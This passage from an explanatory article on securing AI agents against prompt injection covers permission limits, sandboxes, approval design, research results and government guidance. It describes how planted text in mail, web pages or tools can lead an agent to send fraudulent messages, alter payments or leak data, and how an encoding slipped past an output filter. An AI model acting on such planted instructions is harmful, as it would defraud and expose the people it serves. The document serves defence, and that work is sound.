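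An agent with only two of the properties can still be dangerous. For example, an agent with no access to private data could read a malicious web page and then send fraudulent messages from the company's address. The rule is a quick way to find the worst designs, but a design that passes it still needs further review.

### Securing the office assistant

Ordinary security controls can close or narrow many of the office assistant's 20 paths from outside content to outward actions (five kinds of content times four actions).

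| Control | What it closes | What work it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to draft mail but not send it | Five paths, from every source to outgoing mail | The employee has to send each reply | She may send a manipulated draft |
| Write access to the payments spreadsheet only | Changes to all other shared files | The assistant can't update contracts or reports | Planted text can still alter a payment |
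| A short list of permitted web addresses | Requests to the attacker's own server | It can't research a new supplier | A listed service may store or forward data |
| No connected tools | Eight paths, because each tool is both a source and an action | It can't use outside services such as a credit check | The other 12 paths remain |
| A sandbox, meaning an isolated computer without the company's keys | Access from malicious code to the employee's files and accounts | It can't run programs on her own computer | It can still misuse any access it has inside the sandbox |
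| Approval for new recipients and new bank details | Automatic completion of the riskiest actions | Some work waits for the employee | She may approve without checking |

Having the assistant draft messages instead of sending them, and removing the connected tools, would reduce the 20 paths to eight. The remaining paths lead from mail, calendars, files and web pages to file edits and web requests. These controls work even if the model follows every planted instruction.

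Rahman and Kim's experiment supports restricting outgoing traffic. Limiting it to a list of permitted destinations blocked every leak. A filter that searched outgoing text for the secret failed completely against an encoding it hadn't been designed for. Splitting the agent into a planner and a reader also reduced leaks to zero, and agents still completed 90% of their tasks.

The restriction has to cover every program that can contact the outside world. A rule that covered only the assistant's web tool would not have stopped EchoLeak, where the employee's browser sent the data out.

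Least privilege applies to how long access lasts as well as what it covers. If the assistant's key works only for one file and expires when the job is done, an attacker who steals it can do little with it. In the Drift breach, short-lived keys would have given the intruders less time to export data, though the keys wouldn't have kept them out.

### Too many requests for approval

Asking the employee to approve every action has the same problem as the detector, because attacks are rare. When almost every request is harmless, she is likely to start clicking "yes" without reading. Suppose the assistant asks her 50 times a day, or 11,000 times in a year of 220 working days, and an attacker caused one of those requests. At ten seconds each, she would spend about 30 hours a year on approvals.

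If the assistant asks only about new recipients and new bank details, she might get two requests a week, or about 90 a year. She would then have time to ring the supplier.

An approval request also has to show the details the reviewer needs to judge the action. Chang and colleagues note that human review depends on whether the screen shows the text the agent received, and that a reviewer may not understand encoded text even when it is visible. "Send reply to supplier?" gives the employee little information. A better request would include the full address and the attachment, and show whether either came from an outside email.

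Even a clear request for approval can fail to stop an attack when the action looks normal, such as updating a supplier's bank details after a false email announces new ones. The employee needs to check the details through a source that the attacker doesn't control, such as a telephone number already on file.

Designers or operators should decide when an agent must ask for approval, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). If the model made that decision, planted text could lead it to skip the request. The directorate and its partner agencies recommend requiring approval where an error would do serious harm, for example before an agent deletes critical records or sends data out of the network.

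### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

OpenAI doesn't expect a complete solution to prompt injection. In December 2025, writing about ChatGPT Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent, it compared the problem to scams and social engineering, which have never gone away. OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to find new injections and used them to train the browser agent. It also advised users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task didn't need them, and to give it narrow instructions. Ma and colleagues' results on vague requests support the advice about instructions.

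This approach can make attacks rarer and harder, and the falling success rates against Anthropic's newer models show that steady work on a model helps. But it can't guarantee that the next attack will fail. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, and their study is a strong reason to distrust any claim that a trained model or a filter has ended the problem, although it doesn't prove that an effective defence is impossible.

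In their CaMeL paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that a system can guarantee that untrusted text won't trigger certain actions, whatever the model does. The claim is well founded, provided the interpreter works and the policy is right. Under those conditions, an email can't add a step to the plan.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a solution. Designers can already prevent many unauthorised actions if they accept less flexible agents. But an agent that acts on what strangers write still has to judge which statements are true and which requests are reasonable, and people make mistakes about both.

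Governments have so far chosen to contain the harm from prompt injection. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced the *Careful adoption* guidance. Six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) wrote it together. One of them, the UK's NCSC, had already warned that prompt injection might never have a fix like the one for SQL injection.

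The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They recommend an instruction hierarchy and injection filters, but say that input controls only partly mitigate the risks. They also recommend isolation, short-lived keys, phased deployment and a way to reverse an agent's actions. Until security methods mature, they want organisations to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency gains.

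One of their examples closely resembles the office assistant. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker who takes over a minor connected tool can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the trusted agent carries out every action.

The guidance is more useful as a checklist than as a plan, because it contains dozens of recommendations and doesn't rank them by how much protection they give. A small company might buy a filter and postpone the work on permissions, although the research supports doing the permissions work first.

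The limit to low-risk tasks also rules out work that many companies want agents to do. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep exploring and adopting AI to improve their security, while again listing prompt injection among the dangers of agents. Under the May guidance, the accounts employee could reasonably let her assistant sort routine mail and draft simple replies. She would have to deny it access to supplier bank details and the payments spreadsheet, and update them herself.
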